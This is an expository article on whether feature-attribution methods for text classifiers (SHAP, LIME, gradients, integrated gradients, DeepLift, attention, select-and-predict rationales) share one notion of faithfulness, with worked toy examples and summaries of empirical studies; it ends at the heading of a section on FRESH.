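# Whether attribution methods share a single notion of explanation faithfulness

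## Attribution scores, rationales and the question of faithfulness

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a score that represents how much that part mattered to the model's output. In natural language processing, researchers apply these methods mostly to classifiers, which are models that sort texts into a few classes, such as positive and negative or sport and business. A modern text classifier is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model classified a review as positive. Attribution scores are one attempt to explain this. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly represents how the model reached its output, but they have several tests for faithfulness, and these can give conflicting results.

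### A scored film review

In a paper on a software library for comparing attribution methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, work through a one-line film review: "Great movie for a great nap!" Their sentiment classifier gives the review a probability of 0.92 of being positive, 0.06 of being neutral and 0.01 of being negative. That is a mistake, since the joke is that the film sends people to sleep. (The paper's prose has the model answering "Negative", but the printed output is clear.) The classifier takes in the sentence as seven tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text; here the tokens are the six words and the exclamation mark. Three of the library's methods score them as follows, always with respect to the class "positive":

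| Token | SHAP | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

SHAP estimates how much adding a token to various subsets of the other tokens changes the output, on average. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. In the SHAP and LIME columns, a negative score means the token moves the output away from "positive".

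Comparing the sizes of the scores across columns makes little sense. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 24 of them said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. People compare the rankings instead. SHAP puts the two "greats" joint first and "nap" last, while the gradient method and LIME both put "nap" first.

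Users of an explanation often see only the top of the ranking. A rationale is a subset of the input tokens presented as the explanation, without scores. The usual way to get one from attribution scores is top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes an attribution as a vector $\phi$ with one entry per token, and the resulting rationale as $S_k(\phi)$. With k = 2, the rationale for the film review is "Great, great" under SHAP, "nap, movie" under the gradient method and "nap, !" under LIME.

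Turning scores into a rationale requires choosing k and deciding what "highest" means when some scores are negative. Krishna and colleagues rank by magnitude and ignore the sign, whereas Attanasio and colleagues first discard every token with a negative score. The difference is large for LIME on this review, because the second "great" has the largest score by magnitude (−0.24) but the lowest by value. The same seven scores therefore give "great, nap" under the first rule and "nap, !" under the second.

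### Scoring a finished model, or building one around a selection

All of these scores are post-hoc explanations, computed for a classifier that is already trained and that the attribution method leaves unchanged. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In a select-and-predict model, one part selects tokens and a second part makes its prediction from those tokens alone. If the second part receives only "Great" and "great" and outputs "positive", it cannot have used the word "nap". Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, call the predictions of such models inherently faithful for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be tested in the same way as a post-hoc explanation. Their example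 is attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each token draws on the others), which researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on it.

A post-hoc rationale explains a full-text model, the ordinary classifier trained on whole inputs, while the rationale in a select-and-predict model explains a predictor that receives only fragments of them. The same attribution method can produce both kinds of rationale, because a procedure called FRESH takes the token scores of a full-text model, keeps the top tokens and trains a new classifier on them.

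### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness, and they criticize many papers for conflating them. Their example of plausibility alone is a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations that people wrote. For the film review, it might produce "the reviewer calls the film great". The sentence sounds right because the generator has learned to imitate human explanations, and it would sound just as right if the classifier's output had depended on the exclamation mark.

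For the opposite case, imagine a classifier that has learned from its training reviews that enthusiasts use exclamation marks, and outputs "positive" whenever it finds one. The rationale "!" would be exactly correct, but few people would accept it as a reason to think someone liked a film. Real models do learn such shortcuts. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites models for judging whether a second sentence follows from a first that do decently on some datasets when given only the second.

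The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Lyu and colleagues report studies in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender in predicting reoffending and in credit decisions.

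An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted content words more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

### Why there is no answer key

An explanation of a trained language model's prediction cannot be checked against the truth, because nobody has the truth in the required form. Anyone with access to the model can print every number in its computation, but those numbers do not include a measure of how much "great" mattered compared with "nap". People cannot supply that measure from their own reading of the review, because then they would be grading plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if people understood the model well enough to judge the interpretation,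 the interpretation would be unnecessary, and for much the same reason nobody can collect correct explanations to train or score against. They also rule out using the correct class labels as a standard, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, has shifted its priorities substantially towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers can plant a known answer in artificial data or in a specially built model, but that leaves open what happens in models without a planted answer.

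Researchers test the faithfulness of attribution scores indirectly, by checking what the scores imply about the model's behavior. Suppose the scores credit a classifier's "positive" prediction to the word "great", which appears twice in a sentence. Deleting both instances should then lower the probability of "positive" substantially, and keeping only those two words should lower it very little. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop, where larger is better, and sufficiency measures the second, where smaller is better. Other researchers retrain a model on the altered texts and measure its accuracy. Each test relies on further assumptions, for instance that a classifier's output on two words reflects how it processed the whole sentence. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either defines faithfulness informally or equates it with the result of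 a specific test. Lyu and colleagues add that authors typically use a single test, which makes the findings of different studies incompatible.

### Three disagreements that look alike

The trouble with the word "disagreement" in this literature is that it covers three separate observations.

Different attribution methods can rank the tokens differently for one model and one prediction, as they do for the film review. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreement. The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic and compared the top eleven words from each. For most pairs of methods, the share of words that appeared in both lists at the same position was below 0.1. When position was ignored, the share reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient-based methods. *A Comparative Explainability Framework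 for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement among five methods applied to a newer language model. It uses the Jaccard index, the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both together. The index averaged 0.27 for the top twenty tokens, which means two lists had about eight or nine in common. The comparison covered only five abstracts, one per disease category, but these were chosen because they had unambiguous clinical vocabulary and the model classified them correctly, so they should have been easy cases.

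The same attribution method can also rank tokens differently for two models that predict the same class. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that were identical except for the random starting values of their final layers, and compared them only on texts where both predicted the same class. For BERT classifiers on sentences from film reviews, the top quarter of tokens had a Jaccard overlap of 53% under integrated gradients (a refinement of the gradient method) and 63% under SHAP. When a trained classifier was compared with one whose final layers were untrained, the overlap fell to 23% under SHAP but was only slightly lower, at 49%, under integrated gradients.

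Small changes to a trained model can have a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared token rankings from attention weights across ten copies of a language model, each with slightly perturbed model weights. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.637, and "not" and "bad" swapped places 40% of the time. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. Fine-tuning, a more common source of variation than random perturbation, left far fewer pairs of neighbouring tokens unstable.

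When this happens, the method may not have failed. Zafar and colleagues regard it as a failed test because they think models that behave alike should get the same explanation. But they also suggest that the rankings may differ because a review often contains several words of praise, any of which would support the prediction. If one network came to depend on "superb" and the other on "moving", a faithful method should rank the words differently. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, take roughly this second view of their results on tables and images, where equally accurate networks predicted the same class but the attributions pointed to different features. They add that this does not establish that the networks' internal mechanisms differ.

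The remaining disagreement is between tests, which can rank the same explanations or methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, there is a pair of explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how well attribution scores predict changes in the output. The choice of test can therefore change which explanation is rated more faithful, though the proof does not show how often this happens, because a single case satisfies the definition.

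Attanasio and colleagues also ran integrated gradients and gradient-times-input on the film review. Gradient-times-input does slightly better on sufficiency (a drop of 0.44 against 0.50) but slightly worse on comprehensiveness (−0.01 against 0.05). A larger reversal in the same results is less trustworthy. A variant of integrated gradients ranks last of six methods on sufficiency but first on a measure that compares its ranking of tokens with the effect of deleting them one at a time. However, it gave all seven tokens negative scores, and the library discards such tokens before it computes sufficiency, so there was no rationale left to test. The reported drop of 1.00 is presumably a default value, since the largest possible drop was 0.92.

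The best-known experiment found that tests disagreed on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues scored attribution methods by sufficiency on a full-text model, then used some of the same methods to choose the training tokens for FRESH. On news topics, DeepLift scored worse on sufficiency than randomly chosen tokens, while gradient-times-input scored better. Yet the FRESH classifier was more accurate when trained on DeepLift's tokens than on those from gradient-times-input.

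The abstract of that paper says that attribution methods "show conflicting behavior", meaning that their results differ between tests. DeepLift does not pick one set of words after training and another inside FRESH, because FRESH also takes its tokens from scores on a trained model. FRESH does involve a second model, but only that classifier's accuracy is measured. No attribution scores are computed for it, so the conflict is not between one method's token rankings for two models either. The phrase is easy to misread because papers use similar words for different conflicts. Krishna and colleagues write about disagreement between methods and Shanklin and colleagues about disagreement between tests, while Apicella and colleagues use "conflicting" for the importance that two models assign to the same features.

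Keeping the three apart matters because only a disagreement between tests casts doubt on the idea of faithfulness itself. If all tests ranked the methods in the same order, practitioners could settle the clash between SHAP and LIME over "nap" by using whichever method ranked higher. They would benefit from such a solution. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed practitioners either relying on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the disagreement. When the tests reverse the order, practitioners can't choose a method this way until someone explains the reversal. One of the tests may measure faithfulness badly, or the tests may measure different properties that share a name. Or, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, there may be a single requirement that leaves so much unspecified that the designers of each test have to fill in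 the rest.

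## Why attribution methods rank the same tokens differently

"How much a token mattered" is also underspecified, because measuring it requires choosing what to compare the actual text with: the text without that token, an empty text, or a copy in which the token's representation has shifted slightly. The main attribution methods choose differently. On a model small enough to check by hand, they give contradictory results even though each is computed correctly.

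### A model with three tokens

Suppose a film review contains "superb", "moving" and an exclamation mark, and a classifier's score for "positive" is

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

Here $x_1$ stands for "superb", $x_2$ for "moving" and $x_3$ for the exclamation mark, and each is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. One adjective raises the score by 1 and a second adds nothing, while the exclamation mark always adds 0.3. The full text scores 1.3, and the baseline, an empty text, scores 0.

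| Method | Question it answers | superb | moving | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How far does the output fall if only this token is missing? | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Input times gradient | How does the output respond to a tiny rescaling of this token? | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | What is this token's share of the rise from the baseline, if all tokens fade in together? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
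| DeepLift | What is its share of that rise, going by a run on the baseline and a run on the text? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | How much does this token add on arrival, averaged over all orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| LIME, distant copies count for little | What is its weight in the best simple sum near the full text? | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| LIME, distant copies count for more | The same, over a wider range of copies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

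The exclamation mark ranks first in three rows and last in four. Leave-one-out correctly shows that removing either adjective alone does not lower the review's score, and Shapley values correctly show that the two adjectives together account for most of it.

**Leave-one-out**, also called occlusion, is the simplest to compute:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Deleting "superb" leaves the score at 1.3 because "moving" is still present, so "superb" gets 0. "Moving" gets 0 for the same reason. When the model needs both tokens together, the method gives them too much credit if the scores are expected to sum to the output. For a model that outputs $x_1 x_2$, deleting either token reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each token gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to 2.

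**Input times gradient** uses the derivative of the output, its rate of change as the input changes:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a language model, $x_i$ is the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the score sums the products over that list. In the toy model, $x_1 + x_2$ equals 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either adjective's value doesn't change the output. The result matches leave-one-out only because of the cap chosen for this example. If the cap were 1.5, deleting an adjective would lower the output by 0.5, but the gradient would still be zero.

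**Integrated gradients** averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the inputs for all three tokens increase together. Until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the adjectives sum to less than 1 and each has a slope of 1. After that, the cap holds their sum at 1 and their slopes are 0, so each slope averages 0.5 over the whole path. The scores add up to 1.3, which equals the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

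**DeepLift** also compares the input with the baseline, but it does not follow the line between them. It runs the network on both inputs and, at each nonlinear unit, replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the toy model, the sum of the adjectives goes from 0 to 2 while the capped value goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half and each adjective gets 0.5. The score can therefore stay above zero where the gradient is zero.

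**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. For $n$ tokens,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of tokens that exclude $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. "Superb" arrives before "moving" in half of all orders and adds 1. In the other half it adds nothing. Twenty tokens already have more than a million subsets, so software estimates the sum. KernelSHAP does so by weighted regression, Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLift.

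Defining $v(S)$ also requires choosing what input replaces the absent tokens. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common options: insert a fixed reference, average over substitutes drawn without regard to the tokens still present, or average over substitutes that are likely given those tokens. The two averages give the same result only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence are not. SHAP values reported for the same word can therefore be different quantities.

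**LIME** makes its altered copies of the text by removing random tokens, then chooses the weighted sum with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Each $z_i$ indicates whether copy $z$ contains token $i$, the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $w_i$ is the token's score. Readers of the explanation seldom see the setting that controls how much each missing token reduces a copy's weight, but it can reverse the ranking. If each missing token cuts the weight to a tenth, the adjectives get 0.09 each and the exclamation mark comes first. If each missing token halves the weight instead, the adjectives get 0.33 each and the exclamation mark comes last.

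**Attention** has no row in the table because $f$ does not determine the attention weights. An attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors using weights $\alpha_i$ that are positive and sum to 1, and two networks could compute exactly this $f$ with different weights. Each weight measures how much of a token's vector went into the mix, but not how the network then used the mix, which is why *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) cautions that attention-based scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence.

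**Attention times its gradient**, $\alpha_i \cdot \partial f / \partial \alpha_i$, partly corrects rankings based on attention alone. For example, a model that outputs $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ might give a weight of 0.9 to a comma whose $v$ is 0 and a weight of 0.1 to "superb", whose $v$ is 10. Attention alone ranks the comma first. The product gives the comma 0 and "superb" 1, which are their actual contributions to the sum.

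### How far the rankings diverge on real text

The fullest measurements for text come from *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021), which compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLift, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention on five datasets, two for sentiment and three for judging pairs of texts. It explained 500 test examples per dataset for each of two models, a BiLSTM (an older kind of network that reads text in order) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether two methods put each pair of tokens in the same order. τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

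τ averaged 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding attention and comparisons between a SHAP variant and the method it builds on. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.11 means that two methods order a pair of tokens the same way about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Attention's agreement with the other methods was similarly low on both models, at 0.18 and 0.17.

Rank correlation may exaggerate the disagreement between methods. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that tiny differences in score can change the order of tokens that hardly matter, and finds more agreement with Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of their study. For one film-review sentence, τ averages only 0.01 although every method except integrated gradients highlights the word "technically".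 But they also tried Pearson's r on their own data and got similar results, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues also found that, on a table of criminal defendants with seven features, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and input times gradient agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Disagreement was worse on news sentences than on tables, and the researchers suspect that it increases with the number of features.

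Some of the disagreement between methods on text is over which of several neighbouring words to rank highly. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six methods to a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In one example of 13 tokens, 12 were in at least one method's top four. Yet most of the methods picked at least one word from "are standing" and at least one from "are unloading". When the researchers compared syntactic spans (short phrases such as "the ships") instead of tokens, much of the disagreement disappeared. Part of that gain is probably due to chance, since the average input had 24 tokens but only 15 spans, and picks from a shorter list coincide more often.

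The same study found that the methods rank different kinds of tokens highly. Punctuation marks made up roughly a tenth of the top-four tokens under integrated gradients and input times gradient, but not under LIME, SHAP or the plain gradient. The texts normally end in full stops whatever the label, so the model is unlikely to have used them to predict the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods locate the right part of the sentence but miss the exact token. If so, ranking the punctuation highly is an error, even if the methods are meant to measure different things.

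To try to isolate such biases, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in a later experiment reported in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on meaningless strings, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, with random labels. The models performed at chance, but the top-ranked tokens still followed patterns. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly and preferred full stops to commas. The researchers argue that if the model were the only source of bias, every method would show the same one. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a network trained on noise still computes some function, and it may be most sensitive to its first token while full stops contribute more to its total output than commas do.

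Pairwise figures like those from Amsterdam are hard to find for current large language models. The formulas carry over if $f$ stands for the log-probability of the model's reply, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to run input times gradient, a gradient-based SHAP and occlusion on six such models. Most other comparisons score each method against words that people consider important. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3 on the sentence-pair task that Kamp's group used. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap with human choices was 29 for attention, 41 for the plain gradient and 45 for input times gradient, compared with 27 for random words. All three methods selected the same number of words, so their different scores mean that they selected different words.

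The problem persists in newer models. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, integrated gradients often ranked unimportant tokens highest and matched the labelled words worst of four methods. That finding rests on two example sentences in a paper promoting a rival method. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness in four models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, by intervening on the input tokens. They found that the models' own stated rationales picked out faithful subsets of tokens, whereas post-hoc attributions tended to emphasize structural and formatting tokens. The small comparison on DeBERTa-v3 by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues remains the closest recent counterpart to the Amsterdam results.

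### One family of approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a theory of where the disagreement comes from. They show that eight methods all do the same thing: replace the model $f$ with a simple model $g$ that imitates it near the input $x_0$. In their notation the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

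where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed simple models (linear ones, for all eight methods), $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from, also called the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood is Gaussian noise of vanishing size. For integrated gradients it is the input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and differ in how they weight the combinations. DeepLift does not fit the scheme, and the paper does not treat attention.

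The toy model shows why the neighbourhood matters. Close to the full text, the cap binds and $f$ is exactly $1 + 0.3x_3$. Close to the empty text, $f$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2 + 0.3x_3$. No single linear formula is exact in both regions.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best available simple model. Then for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. By definition, every simple model has an error at least that large on some input, so any neighbourhood that includes that input will do. The theorem is therefore very general, but its practical use is limited because the bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody will ever meet. If $f$ is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem no longer rules out an explanation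 that works everywhere.

Attribution methods can rank features differently even for a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The plain gradient returns the weights $w_i$, while integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion return the products $w_i x_i$. A feature with weight 5 and value 0.1 therefore ranks above one with weight 1 and value 2 under the gradient (5 against 1), but below it under the other methods (0.5 against 2). Krishna and colleagues saw the same split in their table of defendants.

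Han and colleagues then evaluated the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from country statistics. They disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and input times gradient did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. A test favours methods built on the same kind of disturbance it uses, so two tests can rank the methods differently for the same reason that the methods rank features differently.

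### What a score can reveal about the model

The function-approximation view leaves open whether a user can learn anything reliable from a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a negative result for methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and linearity. They use linearity to mean that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

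They imagine a user who looks at a score and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

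$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the score and flips a coin achieves equality, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Comparing the toy model $f$ with a second model, $h = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3$, shows why. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) for both, but slightly weakening "superb" lowers the output of $h$ and doesn't change the output of $f$. Completeness makes the scores sum to the total rise in output from the baseline, and that rise can occur anywhere between the baseline and the input. The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $h$, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always correctly answers questions about the effect of such a change if the change is sufficiently small.

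The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline lying outside the small region of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any chosen way inside that region and vary freely outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, so attribution methods might do better on a trained network. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of several datasets. On tabular data, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, while gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, no method clearly beat random guessing.

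None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't fit text well. Embeddings are continuous, but almost no point near the embedding of "superb" corresponds to a word. People usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Whether a word is present has only two possible values, and the researchers extend their argument only to discrete features with more than a few. To find out what removing a word does, they would in any case recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs and looking at the results.

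Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the theorem's two conditions, but the theorem shows that one can infer little from their scores about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement "mathematically unavoidable". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common post-hoc explanations give a user no new information under weak or no assumptions about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

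### Does disagreement mean that at most one method is faithful?

In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated weakly with input times gradient and leave-one-out, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then began to present closer agreement with established methods as a sign of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues argue that if agreement is the standard, results like theirs on DistilBERT imply that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal ranking. They reject the standard rather than accept that conclusion, because several rankings might be equally faithful summaries of one model.

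The toy model supports them. The methods' disagreement implies that at most one is faithful only if each prediction has exactly one correct ranking. We know $f$ completely, including every coefficient, but this doesn't determine whether "superb" or the exclamation mark mattered more. To answer that, we first have to decide what "mattered" means.

Once someone makes that decision, the inference works. If the question is which single deletion lowers the output most, the exclamation mark is the correct answer and integrated gradients gives a wrong one. Some of the measured disagreement also comes from a method being wrong. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, yet in the Amsterdam experiments on DistilBERT, the τ between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. Neely and colleagues say only that the two are not interchangeable, but a stronger conclusion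 seems justified. If both estimate the same Shapley values, at least one of them estimates the ranking badly.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. Grad-SHAP agrees with integrated gradients largely because it contains that method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so developers can adjust how much the methods agree. Agreement alone does not show whether a model trained this way has become simpler and easier to explain or just produces matching scores.

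Excusing every disagreement as a difference of question is risky, because any list of numbers is a correct answer to some question. Even random scores are faithful to the random number generator that produced them. "Faithful" excludes nothing unless the question is one about the model that the user wants answered, and users seldom state it. Sarpong and Commey want authors to publish the baseline, the treatment of absent features and similar choices along with every ranking, which would at least show which question a method had answered. Publishing them would not satisfy the data scientist who told Krishna and colleagues that explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". For the three-token review, leave-one-out and Shapley values cannot agree on that unless one of them is computed incorrectly.

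## How select-and-predict models work and what they guarantee

Leave-one-out and Shapley values explain an already trained classifier. Select-and-predict models instead contain a predictor that receives only a few of the input words.

### Training the selector and the predictor together

Most later work starts from a design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. One network, the generator, reads the whole text $x$ and gives each word a probability of being selected. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask $z$, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each of the others. A second network, which they call the encoder, receives only the selected words and predicts the label $y$. The training data consist of texts and labels, so nothing in them tells the generator which words are the right ones. For one text and one mask, the cost is

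$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \|\text{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second counts the selected words. Without it, the generator could select everything and the model would be an ordinary classifier. The third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. When Lei and colleagues extracted rationales from beer reviews, they set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text then add $7\lambda_1$ to the loss (three words, one start and one stop), while three scattered words add $15\lambda_1$ (three words, three starts and three stops).

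This design is hard to train because a word is either in or out. A tiny change to the generator alters the probabilities but not the mask already drawn, so the prediction error provides no derivative for adjusting the generator. Averaging the cost over all possible masks would solve the problem, but the average beer review has 145 words and therefore more than $10^{43}$ masks. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few masks and use the identity

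$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost} \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. Training then makes costly masks less likely. The estimate is noisy, since a single number judges the whole mask and a useful word gets the same verdict as the useless ones drawn with it.

The two networks also depend on each other before either works well, which *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls a "chicken and egg" dilemma. The generator needs the predictor's feedback to find useful words, and the predictor can learn only from the words it receives. The predictor can also fit words that carry little information. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a random tenth of each beer review, and its training accuracy reached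 about 95%. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little usable sentiment. The first predictor had overfitted and did poorly on new reviews. In joint training, a predictor like this reinforces the generator's selection of meaningless words.

The original design still worked well on beer reviews. Annotators marked which sentences discussed a beer's appearance, smell or palate, and 96%, 95% and 80% of the selected words, respectively, fell inside the right sentences. For words chosen by attention weights, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%. This is evidence of plausibility because it shows that the selected words were about the right subject, regardless of how the encoder used them.

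Later designs make the selection easier to train. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw for each word with a distribution called HardKuma. They stretch a distribution between 0 and 1 slightly past both ends, then set draws below 0 to 0 and draws above 1 to 1. In their illustrative example, a word gets exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Each draw is a smooth function of random noise almost everywhere, so the selector can be trained using the derivative of the prediction error. The expected number of selected words has an exact formula, which lets developers aim for a fixed share of the text. With 7% of words selected, precision on palate rose to 90%. But values between 0 and 1 are still possible at test time, and the predictor then receives a scaled-down representation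 of the word.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021) removed the randomness in *SPECTRA*. Their selector scores each word, adds a bonus for selecting neighbouring words together, and looks for the best selection within a budget, such as 20% of the text. A quadratic term makes the solution change gradually with the scores so that ordinary training works, though here too mask values can fall between 0 and 1. They measured classification by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, weights all classes equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Over five training runs on long film reviews, SPECTRA scored between 0.89 and 0.90, while the design of Lei and colleagues scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

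### FRESH step by step

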